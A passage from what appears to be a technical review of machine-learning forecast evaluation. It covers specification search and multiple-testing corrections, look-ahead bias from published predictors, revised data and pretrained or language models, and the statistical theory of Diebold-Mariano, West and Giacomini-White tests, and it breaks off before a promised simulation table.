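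An early choice of model can go out of date as the training window grows. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* reports that longer windows raised the average return of neural networks from 0.87% to 1.41% a month, but that of boosted trees only from 1.41% to 1.45%. Boosted trees worked well with five years of data, while the networks needed at least fifteen to match them. A researcher who chose between them on short windows would have seen a lead of 0.54 points for the trees and, by fixing that choice, would have excluded the networks before longer windows cut the lead to 0.04 points.

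Stock portfolio returns are very noisy, so these studies probably overstate how much the specification matters for a smoother series such as unemployment. For unemployment, Chi and colleagues found only a modest gap between validation and test results at the upper quantiles.

### Reporting and declaring the search

The simplest remedy is to report every specification tried, so that readers can judge how much the best result may owe to luck. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report even the number of attempts. The number matters because enough attempts can produce a good result by chance. A worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio (its average return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility) has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$ when measured over $y$ years. The best of 45 independent worthless strategies tested on five years of data should therefore have a measured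 Sharpe ratio of about 1, which many investors would consider good.

*Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* (2024) reports its search more fully. It tunes on early US data, with a first training sample of 1973–1989, and prints the loss for the settings it compared. The tables also show that the researchers chose the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) before they compared architectures. This weakens the search because each architecture was tested with settings that suited a different network.

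Some finance researchers recommend reporting results for the major choices, while others want the entire distribution, which covered 69,120 specifications in one study of simple stock portfolios. Lalwani and colleagues think that reporting the entire distribution would take too much computation for machine learning. They suggest finding the most influential choices in a small trial and reporting results across those.

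When the specification is frozen and the grid is small, the researcher can run every candidate through the test. In the 600-month example, the frozen winner's score would be the main result, with the scores of the other 19 penalties beside it. If the winner's test score is close to the median, the search achieved little. The risk is that the researcher, having seen all 20 scores, reports a different one as the main result.

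Declaring the grid in advance keeps the researcher from changing it after seeing results. It also fixes the number of trials, a number that some of the corrections below require. The winning setting's validation score is still just as optimistic, however. The declared grid can also still consist entirely of poor settings, in which case the researcher has, in Timmermann's terms, locked in poor forecasts.

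### Testing the best of many

White's reality check, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000, asks whether the best of $K$ candidates beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. Let $\bar d_k$ be the average amount by which candidate $k$'s loss falls below the benchmark's over $P$ forecasts. The test statistic is the largest of these gains,

$$V=\max_k\sqrt{P}\,\bar d_k .$$

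To learn how large $V$ would be by luck alone, the researcher draws blocks of consecutive months at random, with replacement, until there are $P$ months again. In each artificial sample the researcher recomputes every candidate's average gain $\bar d_k^{*}$, subtracts its original gain, and takes the maximum:

$$V^{*}=\max_k\sqrt{P}\,(\bar d_k^{*}-\bar d_k).$$

Subtracting the original gain imposes the null hypothesis that no candidate has an advantage. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which $V^{*}$ is at least as large as $V$. Because all candidates use the same months in each draw, the method accounts for their correlation without estimating an effective number of trials.

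A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gain of about 1.64 standard errors for a single candidate, 2.80 for the best of 20 independent candidates, and 3.28 for the best of 100. The 1.64 threshold is enough for a specification frozen before the test and scored alone. The researcher needs a higher threshold when drawing conclusions from validation scores, or when scoring several specifications on the test period and highlighting the best.

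Adding many poor candidates can raise $V^{*}$ and hide a good one. A later version by the economist Peter Hansen, the test for superior predictive ability, reduces their influence. Nikolopoulos points out a more basic limit, which is that both tests assume the researcher knows every specification tried. In machine learning, these also include specifications from abandoned scripts, earlier versions of the grid, and settings copied from papers that had already searched the same data.

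Nikolopoulos therefore proposes auditing the whole procedure by running it unchanged on simulated data with no real predictability. If it often finds a significant result there, the procedure is faulty, even if nobody can count the trials. A procedure can pass the audit and still miss real patterns. In one check, the signal was weak and appeared only after very large price moves. The procedure detected it 4.8% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. Nikolopoulos built the audit for returns, and a macroeconomic version would need different simulated data.

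*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* proposes a way to estimate how likely a search is to select an overfit specification. In the 600-month example, the method divides the 180 validation months into 12 blocks of 15. There are 924 ways to choose six of the blocks. For each, the researcher finds the candidate that performs best on the chosen six and records its rank on the other six. The estimate is the share of the 924 choices in which that candidate ranks below the median on the other six.

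The estimate can be high for a harmless reason. If all 20 penalties are equally good, the winner's rank on the other blocks is random and the estimate is about 50%, even though any of them would do. The method also mixes early and late months in both halves, so it measures noise in the selection and gives little evidence on whether a setting chosen in the 1980s still works in the 2000s. Testing that requires keeping the halves in time order.

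### Averaging instead of picking

A researcher can avoid choosing a winner by averaging the forecasts of several specifications. *Diversification Across Predictors* argues for combining linear and non-linear models because their errors have different causes. If the linear model's squared error from missing the non-linear part is $b^2$, the network's from estimation noise is $v$, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two forecasts has an error of

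$$\frac{b^2+v}{4}.$$

At month 500 of the earlier example, the linear model and the network each have an error of 2% of the noise variance, and the average of their forecasts has an error of 1%. The average is more accurate than the better model as long as the worse model's error is less than three times the better model's. With the average, the forecaster also doesn't have to decide when to switch from the linear model to the network.

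Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach tried two averages, one over all the neural networks and one over all the non-linear methods, and both had higher mean and median returns than any of the nine individual algorithms. Averaging helps less when the candidates make similar mistakes, as networks that differ only in the number of layers often do, and a grid of poor settings produces a poor average. But for squared error and the pinball loss, the average forecast's loss cannot exceed the average loss of its members, so averaging protects against choosing the worst one.

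If the researcher declares the grid beforehand and averages the forecasts of all its members with equal weights, no specification is selected for its validation score, so the average's validation score is as fair a measure as its test score. Choosing the weights by validation scores would make the validation score somewhat too optimistic again. The drawbacks of equal weighting are that the researcher must keep retraining every member, and the result does not show which penalty or architecture works.

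## Knowledge of the later period inside a frozen specification

Even when a researcher freezes the specification and declares the grid before the test, they draw up that grid knowing how the test period turned out. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher builds an unemployment model, chooses its settings on data to 1999 and tests it on 2000–2024. No test month affects the choice among the candidates, so the freeze holds formally. But the researcher knows which predictors economists later published, which types of model later succeeded, and which transformations of the data kept working through 2008 and 2020, and this knowledge can shape the list of candidates. So can the revised figures in the data file, which nobody had in 1999.

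How much this matters depends on the question. An economist may use everything known today to ask whether a relation existed in past data, but finding out how well a forecaster would have done requires a specification the forecaster could have written down at the time.

### Published predictors of stock returns

Finance studies commonly give their models a list of published anomalies, which are company characteristics that researchers have found to predict stock returns, and then start the test decades before most of those findings. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) object to this practice in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. One such anomaly is asset growth, which a 2008 paper linked to later returns. Li and colleagues think investors were unlikely to have singled it out before that research appeared.

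Testing on a later period does not remove the problem. Researchers who published an anomaly in 2008 had usually searched data covering much of a test period that starts in 1987, so those years helped to select the predictor. Re-tuning does not help either, because it changes the penalty or the number of trees but not the list of predictors.

To avoid relying on lists of published anomalies, Li and colleagues applied 76 transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 accounting variables. After they dropped meaningless and redundant combinations, 18,113 signals remained. They trained boosted trees on an expanding window and re-tuned them every year. From 1987 to 2019, they bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold the tenth with the lowest. They then ran the same kind of model on two lists of published anomalies. *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*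 (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives results for portfolios that weight all stocks equally.

| Predictors | Method | Average monthly return | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,113 unselected signals | boosted trees | 0.95% | 1.02 |
| 18,113 unselected signals | simple ranking | not compared here | 1.60 |
| 94 published anomalies | boosted trees | 3.57% | 2.35 |
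| 207 published anomalies | boosted trees | 5.14% | 3.64 |

With the unselected signals, the trees' return was about a quarter of what it was with the 94 anomalies, and their Sharpe ratio was less than half. When stocks were weighted by market value, the return fell to 0.40% a month and the Sharpe ratio to 0.30.

Not all of the gap can be attributed to hindsight. The unselected signals come only from annual accounts, while the published lists also include past returns. One of these, the previous month's return, explains little of the gap, because removing it from the 94 anomalies lowered the monthly return only from 3.57% to 3.04% in the 2023 draft. The models also predicted annual returns from the unselected signals but monthly returns from the 94 anomalies.

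The simple ranking in the table is stronger evidence that hindsight was not the only factor. Each year, it scores every signal by its past record alone, buys the portfolios built on the best tenth and sells those built on the worst. It used the same 18,113 signals as the trees and did much better, so the trees were using the information in them poorly. Its value-weighted Sharpe ratio was 1.17, higher than the 0.81 that Gu and colleagues reported for boosted trees with published predictors over a slightly shorter period.

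In 2023 the researchers attributed the gap mainly to look-ahead, but by 2025 they attributed it to feature engineering, the human work of choosing and transforming predictors. The two explanations overlap, because researchers learned which features to build partly from the years in the test. Even the ranking rule has this problem, because a referee suggested it based on a paper published in 2017.

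The choice of model type can also introduce hindsight. Li and colleagues used LightGBM, software from 2017, for forecasts that begin in 1987. They acknowledge that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may have lacked the algorithms and computing power, so even the lower returns could overstate what was achievable.

### Revised data and inherited lists

Revisions to economic data can be large. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite an average absolute revision to US GDP growth of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. They also cite a study of bond returns in which macroeconomic variables lost much of their predictive power when the researchers used the original releases instead of revised data.

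Their own test uses monthly snapshots of FRED-MD, a standard database of US series, as the public could have seen it in each month from August 1999 to December 2024. They score each forecast against the figures published about six months after the target month.

This careful design still contains some hindsight, which Carriero and colleagues disclose in a footnote. They took the transformation for each series (whether to use its level, change or growth rate) and part of the list of excluded series from a 2016 paper that used the full revised sample. They also dropped series that were later discontinued, which nobody in 1999 could have identified. They call fixing such choices in advance standard practice. The effect on accuracy is probably small, but an expanding window cannot remove it, because the choices are made before the first fit.

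### Pretrained models

The most direct way for the later period to enter a frozen specification is through a pretrained model. Such a model has already learned its weights from a huge collection of text or time series, and the researcher applies it to a new task. Often the researcher keeps the pretrained network unchanged and re-estimates only a final layer:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\hat\beta_t'\,g(x_t;\theta_\tau).$$

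Here $g$ is the pretrained network, which turns the input $x_t$ into a list of numbers. Its weights $\theta_\tau$ are learned from data up to date $\tau$, while the final layer's coefficients $\hat\beta_t$ are estimated on data available at the forecast origin $t$. The expanding window applies only to $\hat\beta_t$. If the network's training data run to 2023, a forecast for 2010 depends on data from the thirteen years that followed, however carefully the researcher re-estimates the final layer.

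Re-estimation can even make the problem worse. If some of $g$'s outputs reflect outcomes in the network's training data, those outputs will have predicted well in the earlier months of the window too, so the final layer will learn to rely on them.

A pretrained model can learn about the test period from related series even when its pretraining data leaves out the target series. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a model trained on the world's stock indices through 2020 can learn the COVID-19 crash and use it to forecast any related series from the same months. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from a city's bus traffic and is then scored on the same city's metro traffic.

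### Does training on future data help?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, tested whether a model trained on the future forecasts the past too well, as seems natural to expect. They used five kinds of time-series model that other researchers had trained from scratch on daily company returns, with a separate version for each year-end. They forecast the returns of the US stock market and 13 others above the safe rate over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, with forecasts starting in 2001.

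For each forecast, they compared the version trained up to the end of the previous year with versions whose training data ran one, two or three years longer. All versions received the same past returns and the same target, so only the weights differed. In a second design, they used a single version (2000, 2009 or 2023) throughout the test.

The time-limited models forecast well enough to make the comparison meaningful. The smallest had a squared error 3.45% below that of the historical average at one month and 15.12% below at six months. With training on US companies, the later versions did worse than the time-limited one in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median loss of accuracy was 5.94% of the historical average's squared error. At the median, an investor who used the later versions to divide money between US stocks and a safe asset would have been worse off by the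 equivalent of 1.77 percentage points a year. Results were similar in the single-version design, where the time-limited forecasts did better in 52 of 60 comparisons.

Simple algebra shows how extra information can do harm. Let $e$ be the error of the time-limited forecast and $D$ the change in the forecast when a later version replaces it. The reduction in squared error is

$$e^2-(e-D)^2=2eD-D^2.$$

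If the time-limited forecast is one point too low, raising it by half a point cuts the squared error by 0.75, while lowering it by half a point adds 1.25. If both are equally likely, the average squared error rises by 0.25, which is $D^2$. To reduce the average error, a revision therefore has to go in the right direction often enough to offset this increase. The later versions changed the forecasts a great deal, in one case reversing the predicted sign in 27.9% of months, but the changes were too weakly related to the original errors to reduce the average squared error.

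The results were less one-sided with other training data. When the models learned from companies around the world, the later versions did better than the time-limited ones in 12 of the 20 US combinations, with a median gain of 1.37%. Adding data on investment factors turned the median back into a loss, of 3.64%.

Moving from a version two years old to the time-limited one improved US accuracy by 0.72 points on average, but adding one more year, which crossed the forecast origin, reduced it by 5.65 points. This drop is hard to explain. Each version was trained independently, so some random variation is expected, but that should affect both steps. Chen and colleagues measure the drop without identifying the patterns that cause it. The backtest score of a future-trained model is therefore not even a reliable upper limit on what a forecaster could have achieved.

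### Headlines and memorised outcomes

The evidence for an inflated score is stronger when language models read news. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DATEDGPT*, 2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text with a different cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They had the models classify 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and compared the answers with the next day's return.

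In the time-limited test, a model whose training data ended the year before classified each year's headlines. A portfolio that bought on good news and sold on bad had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model classified the headlines of every year, the ratio rose to 3.65. The return associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the signal rose from 0.283% to 0.330%.

Yan and colleagues also report a look-ahead premium of 26.4 basis points. They split the 2024 model's signal into the time-limited signal and the remainder, and the premium is the return associated with one standard deviation of the remainder. The results of the two tests themselves differ by only 4.7 basis points. Some of that difference may come from better reading, since the 2024 model also did slightly better than the 2013 model on general language tests, although Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely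 explanation. For ChronoGPT, another family of dated models, the premium was not statistically significant, but those models predicted returns poorly.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a test that needs no dated models. They give a language model only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The model's combined probability for "up" and "down" measures how strongly it recalls the outcome. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999.

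The researchers then estimate the regression

$$Y=\beta_1\hat\mu+\beta_2 M+\beta_3(M\times\hat\mu)+\text{error},$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat\mu$ the model's forecast from the text and $M$ the recall measure. If the forecasts draw on memory, they should be more accurate where recall is strong, so $\beta_3$ should be positive. On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 it was. A rise of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. In a second application, which used earnings calls to predict company investment two quarters ahead, the figure was about 12%.

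The model's recall fell almost to zero for dates after its training data ended in December 2023, and $\beta_3$ was no longer significant. The loss of significance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may recall the days with the most news coverage, and headlines may matter more on those days. After the cutoff the recall measure no longer identifies those days, so the test cannot exclude this explanation. A more convincing result is that the model's recalled direction, without any headline, predicted the next day's return within the training period. The test can also show only that memory contributes to a forecast, not how much accuracy would remain without it.

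### Where the bias was small

He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used the final-layer design in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They trained a language model for each year from 1999 to 2024, used it to convert headlines into numbers, and estimated a ridge regression of the next day's returns on those numbers every month. Each forecast used the average coefficients of all earlier months. From 2008 to 2023, portfolios based on the yearly models did about as well as those based on Llama 3.1, a much larger model with later training data. Size and look-ahead should both have favoured Llama, so neither seems to have added much. He, Lv and colleagues point out that the regression can compensate for a weaker language model, so the result may not carry over to models that answer directly.

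In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) checked which US rain gauges were in the training files of Chronos, a widely used pretrained forecasting model. They compared its loss on 299 stretches of data from those files with its loss on 300 stretches from neighbouring gauges that were not in them, all from 2010–2014. The stretches in the training files were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that having seen a gauge could have lowered the loss by at most 5.2%, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

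They also planted copies of series in the training data of several models. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast a copied series noticeably better, whereas each day of the rain records probably appeared only about once in Chronos's training data. A famous economic series could appear many times in a training collection, from different sources, so the rain result may not apply to US unemployment. A 5% difference is also not small in macroeconomics. Carriero and colleagues' model beat a simple autoregression by a median of about 3% one month ahead, although the two percentages measure different kinds of loss.

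The studies differ in how easily a model can recognise what it is forecasting. A headline often identifies one company and one event, while a time-series model usually receives a column of numbers without a name or date. That may be why memorised outcomes show up more clearly in the news studies, though none of them tests this explanation directly.

### Guards against hindsight and their costs

Dated model versions keep later data out of the weights, but they take a lot of computation and are weak by current standards. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 GPU hours for each model, or 24,000 for all twelve. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports that its dated models are weaker than current ones and proposes them as a conservative yardstick for measuring look-ahead. Dated versions can also have an architecture from a later period. The models of Chen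 and colleagues use designs that did not exist at most of the forecast dates.

A small model can make this guard practical for numerical forecasts. Carriero and colleagues first trained theirs on ten million artificial series, which took about 28 hours. They then adapted it to each monthly snapshot, using artificial data from economic models fitted to that snapshot alone. Each update took under 45 minutes, so all 305 snapshots would take at most about 230 hours. The typical error across 123 series was about the same as that of Chronos-2, a much larger pretrained model with no such protection. For unemployment one month ahead, however, Chronos-2's error was 19% lower than a simple autoregression's, while the small model's was only 4% lower. A Bayesian regression estimated on the snapshots alone also achieved a 19% reduction, so Chronos-2's lead need not come from look-ahead.

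Using the original data releases removes the effect of revisions. The main drawback is a shorter history, since the FRED-MD snapshots begin in August 1999. A study that chooses its settings on the 1980s and 1990s, as Chi and colleagues did, cannot get matching snapshots for those years. The researcher must also handle series that arrive at different times and a collection that grew from 112 to 126 series, and must decide which later release counts as the outcome.

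A specification published before the outcomes existed contains no hindsight about them. For example, the five network architectures of Gu and colleagues appeared in 2018, so a researcher could test them without change on returns from January 2019. That gives 95 months through November 2026. If months are independent, the standard error of the average loss is almost 80% larger than with 300 months. Choosing which paper to test can still bring in some hindsight, because researchers in 2026 are more likely to remember the specifications that kept working. A researcher can also apply the same rule to single predictors, adding each one to the model only after its publication. The backtest then excludes each predictor's years before publication, which were often the most profitable. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that anomaly returns were 58% lower after publication than in the original samples.

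Live forecasts give the strongest protection, because nobody can know an outcome that has not happened. TS-Arena is a platform on which researchers register forecasts before the outcomes exist. But *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, points out that researchers have to wait months for the results. A twelve-month unemployment forecast cannot be scored for a year, and ten years of monthly forecasts yield only 120 scores. Forecasting many series at once gives less extra evidence than it might seem to, because a recession moves most of them together. If the researcher changes the model halfway through, the new version has to start its own record.

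## What the average score measures, and when significance tests hold

An expanding-window test averages the loss across many trained models, so the result does not describe any single one. In the 600-month example, the 180 test forecasts come from 180 sets of weights under one specification, the first estimated on 419 training pairs and the last on 598. If the economy is stable, the later forecasts are more accurate on average because their weights were estimated on more data.

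This effect grows with the number of weights. In a linear regression with no penalty and $k$ normally distributed predictors, estimation noise raises the expected squared forecast error by $k/(n-k-1)$ of the noise variance, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. With ten predictors, this increase shrinks by less than one percentage point over the test period. With 130 predictors, it falls from 45% at the start to 28% at the end and averages 35%. A forecaster in month 600 would face only the 28% increase, so the average score understates how accurate the model has become.

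### Two kinds of accuracy

Clark and McCracken distinguish two quantities that an average loss could estimate. One is the model's accuracy at its ideal weights $\theta^*$, the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. The other is its accuracy with the weights $\hat\theta_T$ that the researcher actually estimated:

$$E\,L\big(y_{T+h},f(x_T;\theta^*)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad E\,L\big(y_{T+h},f(x_T;\hat\theta_T)\big).$$

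The econometrician Kenneth West developed a theory for the first target in 1996. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) addresses the second, so its tests compare whole forecasting methods, including their estimation error.

The two targets can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier comparison of a linear model with a neural network, the network is always better at its ideal weights, by 2% of the noise variance. Estimating the weights adds extra noise to its forecasts, which averages about 2% over the test period, so its expected gain is almost zero. The two methods are therefore about equally accurate over the test, even though the relation has a non-linear part.

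When the specification is frozen and the weights are re-estimated, the second target is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. The procedure under test includes the estimation at each date, and noise in those estimates would have made the forecaster's own predictions less accurate. The first target suits an economist who asks whether a predictor or a non-linear term carries any information at all. However, most of the theory that allows an expanding window concerns the first target.

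### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The usual significance test comes from Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the loss of model A minus the loss of model B for forecast $t$, and let $\bar d$ be its mean over $P$ forecasts. The statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt P\,\bar d}{\hat\omega},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(1-\frac{j}{J+1}\Big)\hat\gamma_j,$$

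where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\hat\gamma_j$ its covariance with the value $j$ months earlier. The researcher chooses the number of lags $J$. If the models are equally accurate and the theory applies, $DM$ follows a standard normal distribution in a long test, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

If the loss differences in the 600-month example average 0.05, have a standard deviation of 0.40 and are uncorrelated, the statistic is 1.68. Longer horizons weaken the evidence because neighbouring targets overlap. If the correlation between the loss differences of twelve-month forecasts falls linearly from one to zero as the gap between them grows to twelve months, the 169 forecasts provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. The same average and standard deviation then give a statistic of about 0.5.

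West extended this approach to models with estimated weights. In his theory, the variance that belongs in the denominator is

$$\Omega=S_{LL}+\lambda_1\,(FBS_{Lg}'+S_{Lg}B'F')+\lambda_2\,FBS_{gg}B'F'.$$

$S_{LL}$ is the long-run variance of the losses at the ideal weights. $F$ is the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights, $S_{gg}$ is the long-run variance of the training errors, $S_{Lg}$ is their covariance with the losses, and $B$ converts training errors into errors in the weights. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the scheme and on the ratio $\pi=P/R$ of test months to initial training months. For the expanding window, $\lambda_1=1-\ln(1+\pi)/\pi$ and $\lambda_2=2\lambda_1$. With 420 initial months and 180 test months, the factors are as follows.

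| Scheme | $\lambda_1$ (covariance term) | $\lambda_2$ (estimation-error term) |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Rolling | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Fixed | 0 | 0.43 |

Pure estimation error counts least under the expanding window because the estimates keep improving. The last two terms vanish if the test period is very short relative to the training sample, or if $F$ is zero. $F$ is zero when the researcher trains and evaluates the model with the same loss, because the ideal weights then minimize that loss, and its slope is zero at the minimum. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic is then valid for non-nested regressions, in which neither model is a special case of the other.

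### Why the Giacomini–White approach needs a limited window

Giacomini and White keep estimation error in their target by letting the number of forecasts grow while the training window stays below a fixed length. With an expanding window, the weights would settle at their ideal values, and their target would become accuracy at those ideal values. The expected difference in accuracy between two models also changes as the window grows. In the example of the linear model and the network, this difference is zero only at month 500, so the hypothesis of equal accuracy at every forecast origin is false even though the economy never changes.

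Limiting the estimation window lets their theory cover nested models and general estimation methods. They intended it to cover the fixed scheme too, but McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which the test statistic diverges even though the null hypothesis is true.

A working paper, McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, sets out the algebra. Model A always forecasts zero. Model B always forecasts $\bar y_R$, the average of the first $R$ observations. The outcome is $y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. McCracken sets $\mu^2=\sigma^2/R$, so that the two models have equal expected squared errors. If $e=\bar y_R-\mu$ is the error in the estimated average, the difference between the losses is

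$$d_t=y_t^2-(y_t-\bar y_R)^2=2\varepsilon_t\,\bar y_R+(\mu^2-e^2).$$

The first part averages out over time, but the second never changes because the researcher estimates $\bar y_R$ only once. With $R=25$ and $\sigma=1$, $\mu$ is 0.2. If the initial average is off by 0.1, model B is better by 0.03 in every test month, and if it is off by 0.3, model B is worse by 0.05. These differences average to zero over all possible initial samples, so the null hypothesis is true. But the researcher has only one initial sample, and multiplying a constant difference by $\sqrt P$ makes the statistic grow without limit as $P$ increases.

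The example also refutes Diebold's 2015 claim that the statistic is asymptotically normal as long as the loss differences are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and covariances do not change over time. McCracken's differences meet that condition, but the correlation between them does not fade as the months get farther apart.

In simulations with 5,000 artificial samples per setting, McCracken found rejection rates far above 5% under the fixed scheme, and these generally rose as the sample grew. The rolling scheme did much better, with rates of 3% to 7% for one-step forecasts, except in tests of only 25 forecasts, where they reached up to 9%. At longer horizons, rates reached 20% in short tests but moved closer to 5% in longer ones. Part of the difficulty is that rolling windows share observations, which makes even one-step loss differences correlated for up to $R-1$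 periods.

Zhu and Timmermann object to the null hypothesis itself in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* Giacomini and White also test a stricter version, in which the two models have the same expected loss given everything known at the forecast origin. For squared error and forecasts $a$ and $b$, the expected difference in loss is

$$(m-a)^2-(m-b)^2=(b-a)(2m-a-b),$$

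where $m$ is the true expected outcome. It is zero only if the forecasts are identical or $m$ lies exactly halfway between them, and this must hold at every date. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that the hypothesis cannot be valid with a rolling window. McCracken did construct an artificial series that satisfies it, in which the expected value is always half the average of the last $R$ observations, so the conclusion must depend on conditions that exclude such series. The construction still supports their practical point, because it works only for one exact window length. Zhu and Timmermann also report substantial errors in the rejection rates of tests of average accuracy, and propose an alternative procedure.

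McCracken mentions two later extensions to expanding windows. Clark and McCracken (2015) test whether the expected difference, averaged over the whole test period, is zero, and Timmermann and Zhu (2017) give theory for the stricter hypothesis. The 2015 hypothesis best matches the average score from an expanding-window test, because it allows the difference to change as the window grows.

### Nested models

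Many forecast comparisons involve nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. For example, a historical-average forecast is a regression with every predictor's coefficient set to zero. If the predictors are useless, the two models are identical at their ideal weights, so their losses there are equal every month. The numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic then contain only estimation error, so the statistic does not follow a normal distribution.

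In 2015, Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed what such a comparison measures. Let $T_n$ be the smaller model's total squared error over the test minus the larger model's, divided by the noise variance. For one-month-ahead linear regressions on an expanding window, with $q$ extra predictors and noise of constant variance,

$$T_n\approx W_n-W_{\rho n}+q\ln\rho,$$

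where $n$ is the full sample and $\rho$ the share of it before the test begins. $W_n$ is the ordinary Wald statistic, which tests whether the $q$ extra coefficients are zero, computed on all the data. $W_{\rho n}$ is the same statistic on the initial sample alone. In simulations with only 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of the equation was between 0.93 and 0.98.

Under the null hypothesis, each extra predictor contributes $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(Z_1^2-Z_2^2)+\ln\rho$ to the limiting distribution, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The distribution is centred below zero because the larger model estimates useless coefficients. In the 600-month example, $\rho$ is 0.7, so one useless predictor lowers the expected out-of-sample R-squared to about −0.2%.

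With two extra predictors, the formula gives a 5% critical value of 1.81, so the larger model must cut the squared error by about 1% of the noise variance per month to be significant. With 50 extra predictors, the critical value is about −5, so the larger model can be significantly better even if its forecasts were less accurate. This can happen because the hypothesis concerns the ideal weights. A reader who wants to know which method forecast better could easily misunderstand the result.

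Splitting the sample to test whether the extra coefficients are zero wastes data. Subtracting $W_{\rho n}$ removes the evidence in the initial sample, which the full-sample Wald test would have used. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the test after 75% of the data instead of 25% loses as much power as discarding 42% of the sample. They still see two reasons to split the sample despite the loss of power. It measures how estimation error affects real-time forecasts, and it makes spurious results from data mining less likely.

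Their equivalence covers least-squares regressions. Chi and colleagues compared penalised networks with a historical quantile, which is also a nested benchmark, and tested the gains against a critical value from the normal distribution. The normal approximation is least reliable when the two forecasts are nearly identical, as they seem to have been at the 5% quantile.

### Estimation risk in flexible models

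West's theory assumes a fixed number of weights and a sample that grows much larger than that number. Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, ask when the ordinary test remains valid for models with more weights than observations. They divide the error in the average loss into two parts:

$$\sqrt P\big(\bar L(\hat\theta)-E L(\theta^*)\big)=\sqrt P\big(\bar L(\theta^*)-E L(\theta^*)\big)+\underbrace{\sqrt P\big(\bar L(\hat\theta)-\bar L(\theta^*)\big)}_{\text{estimation risk}}.$$

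Here $\bar L(\theta)$ is the average test loss at weights $\theta$. The first part is ordinary sampling noise, which the Diebold–Mariano statistic allows for. The second is the extra loss from using estimated weights.

For squared error and a correctly specified model, let $u_t$ be the gap between the forecasts from the estimated and the ideal weights, and $\varepsilon_t$ the unpredictable part of the outcome. The extra loss in month $t$ is $(\varepsilon_t-u_t)^2-\varepsilon_t^2=-2\varepsilon_tu_t+u_t^2$, so the estimation risk is

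$$-\frac{2}{\sqrt P}\sum_t\varepsilon_tu_t+\sqrt P\,\overline{u^2}.$$

The first term has mean zero and disappears as the model learns. The second is always positive, and it grows without limit if the average of $u_t^2$ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt P$. An estimated model can therefore converge to the ideal one while the test of its accuracy becomes less and less valid.

For a regression estimated once on 420 months and tested on 180, using ten predictors shifts the average loss by about 0.2 standard errors, which does little harm. Using fifty shifts it by about 1.1 standard errors, so a nominal 95% interval contains the accuracy at the ideal weights only about 80% of the time. This low coverage is a problem only if the goal is to measure accuracy at the ideal weights. If a forecaster wants to know the accuracy of the method, the extra loss belongs in the measurement.

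Escanciano and Parra prove that estimation risk vanishes under two main conditions. The first is fast learning, which means that $\sqrt P$ times the expected value of $u_t^2$ goes to zero. The second is a zero-mean score, which means that the expected evaluation loss is flat at the ideal weights, like West's condition that $F$ is zero. If the expected loss isn't flat there, small errors in the weights change it in proportion to their size rather than their squared size.

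A penalty of fixed strength on an averaged loss breaks the second condition. It keeps shrinking the weights however large the sample gets, and the unpenalised evaluation loss has a nonzero gradient at the shrunken weights. Chi and colleagues add their penalty to the summed loss, which avoids this problem.

Fast learning is hard to achieve. Without further assumptions about the predictors, the expected $u_t^2$ for the lasso falls only in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log p)/R}$, where $p$ is the number of predictors. Estimation risk is then of order $\sqrt{P(\log p)/R}$, which diverges as $p$ grows even if the test sample is no larger than the training sample. Escanciano and Parra show that no other method can beat this rate in the worst case.

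The simulations use the lasso with as many predictors as observations and repeat each setting 500 times. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy at the ideal weights.

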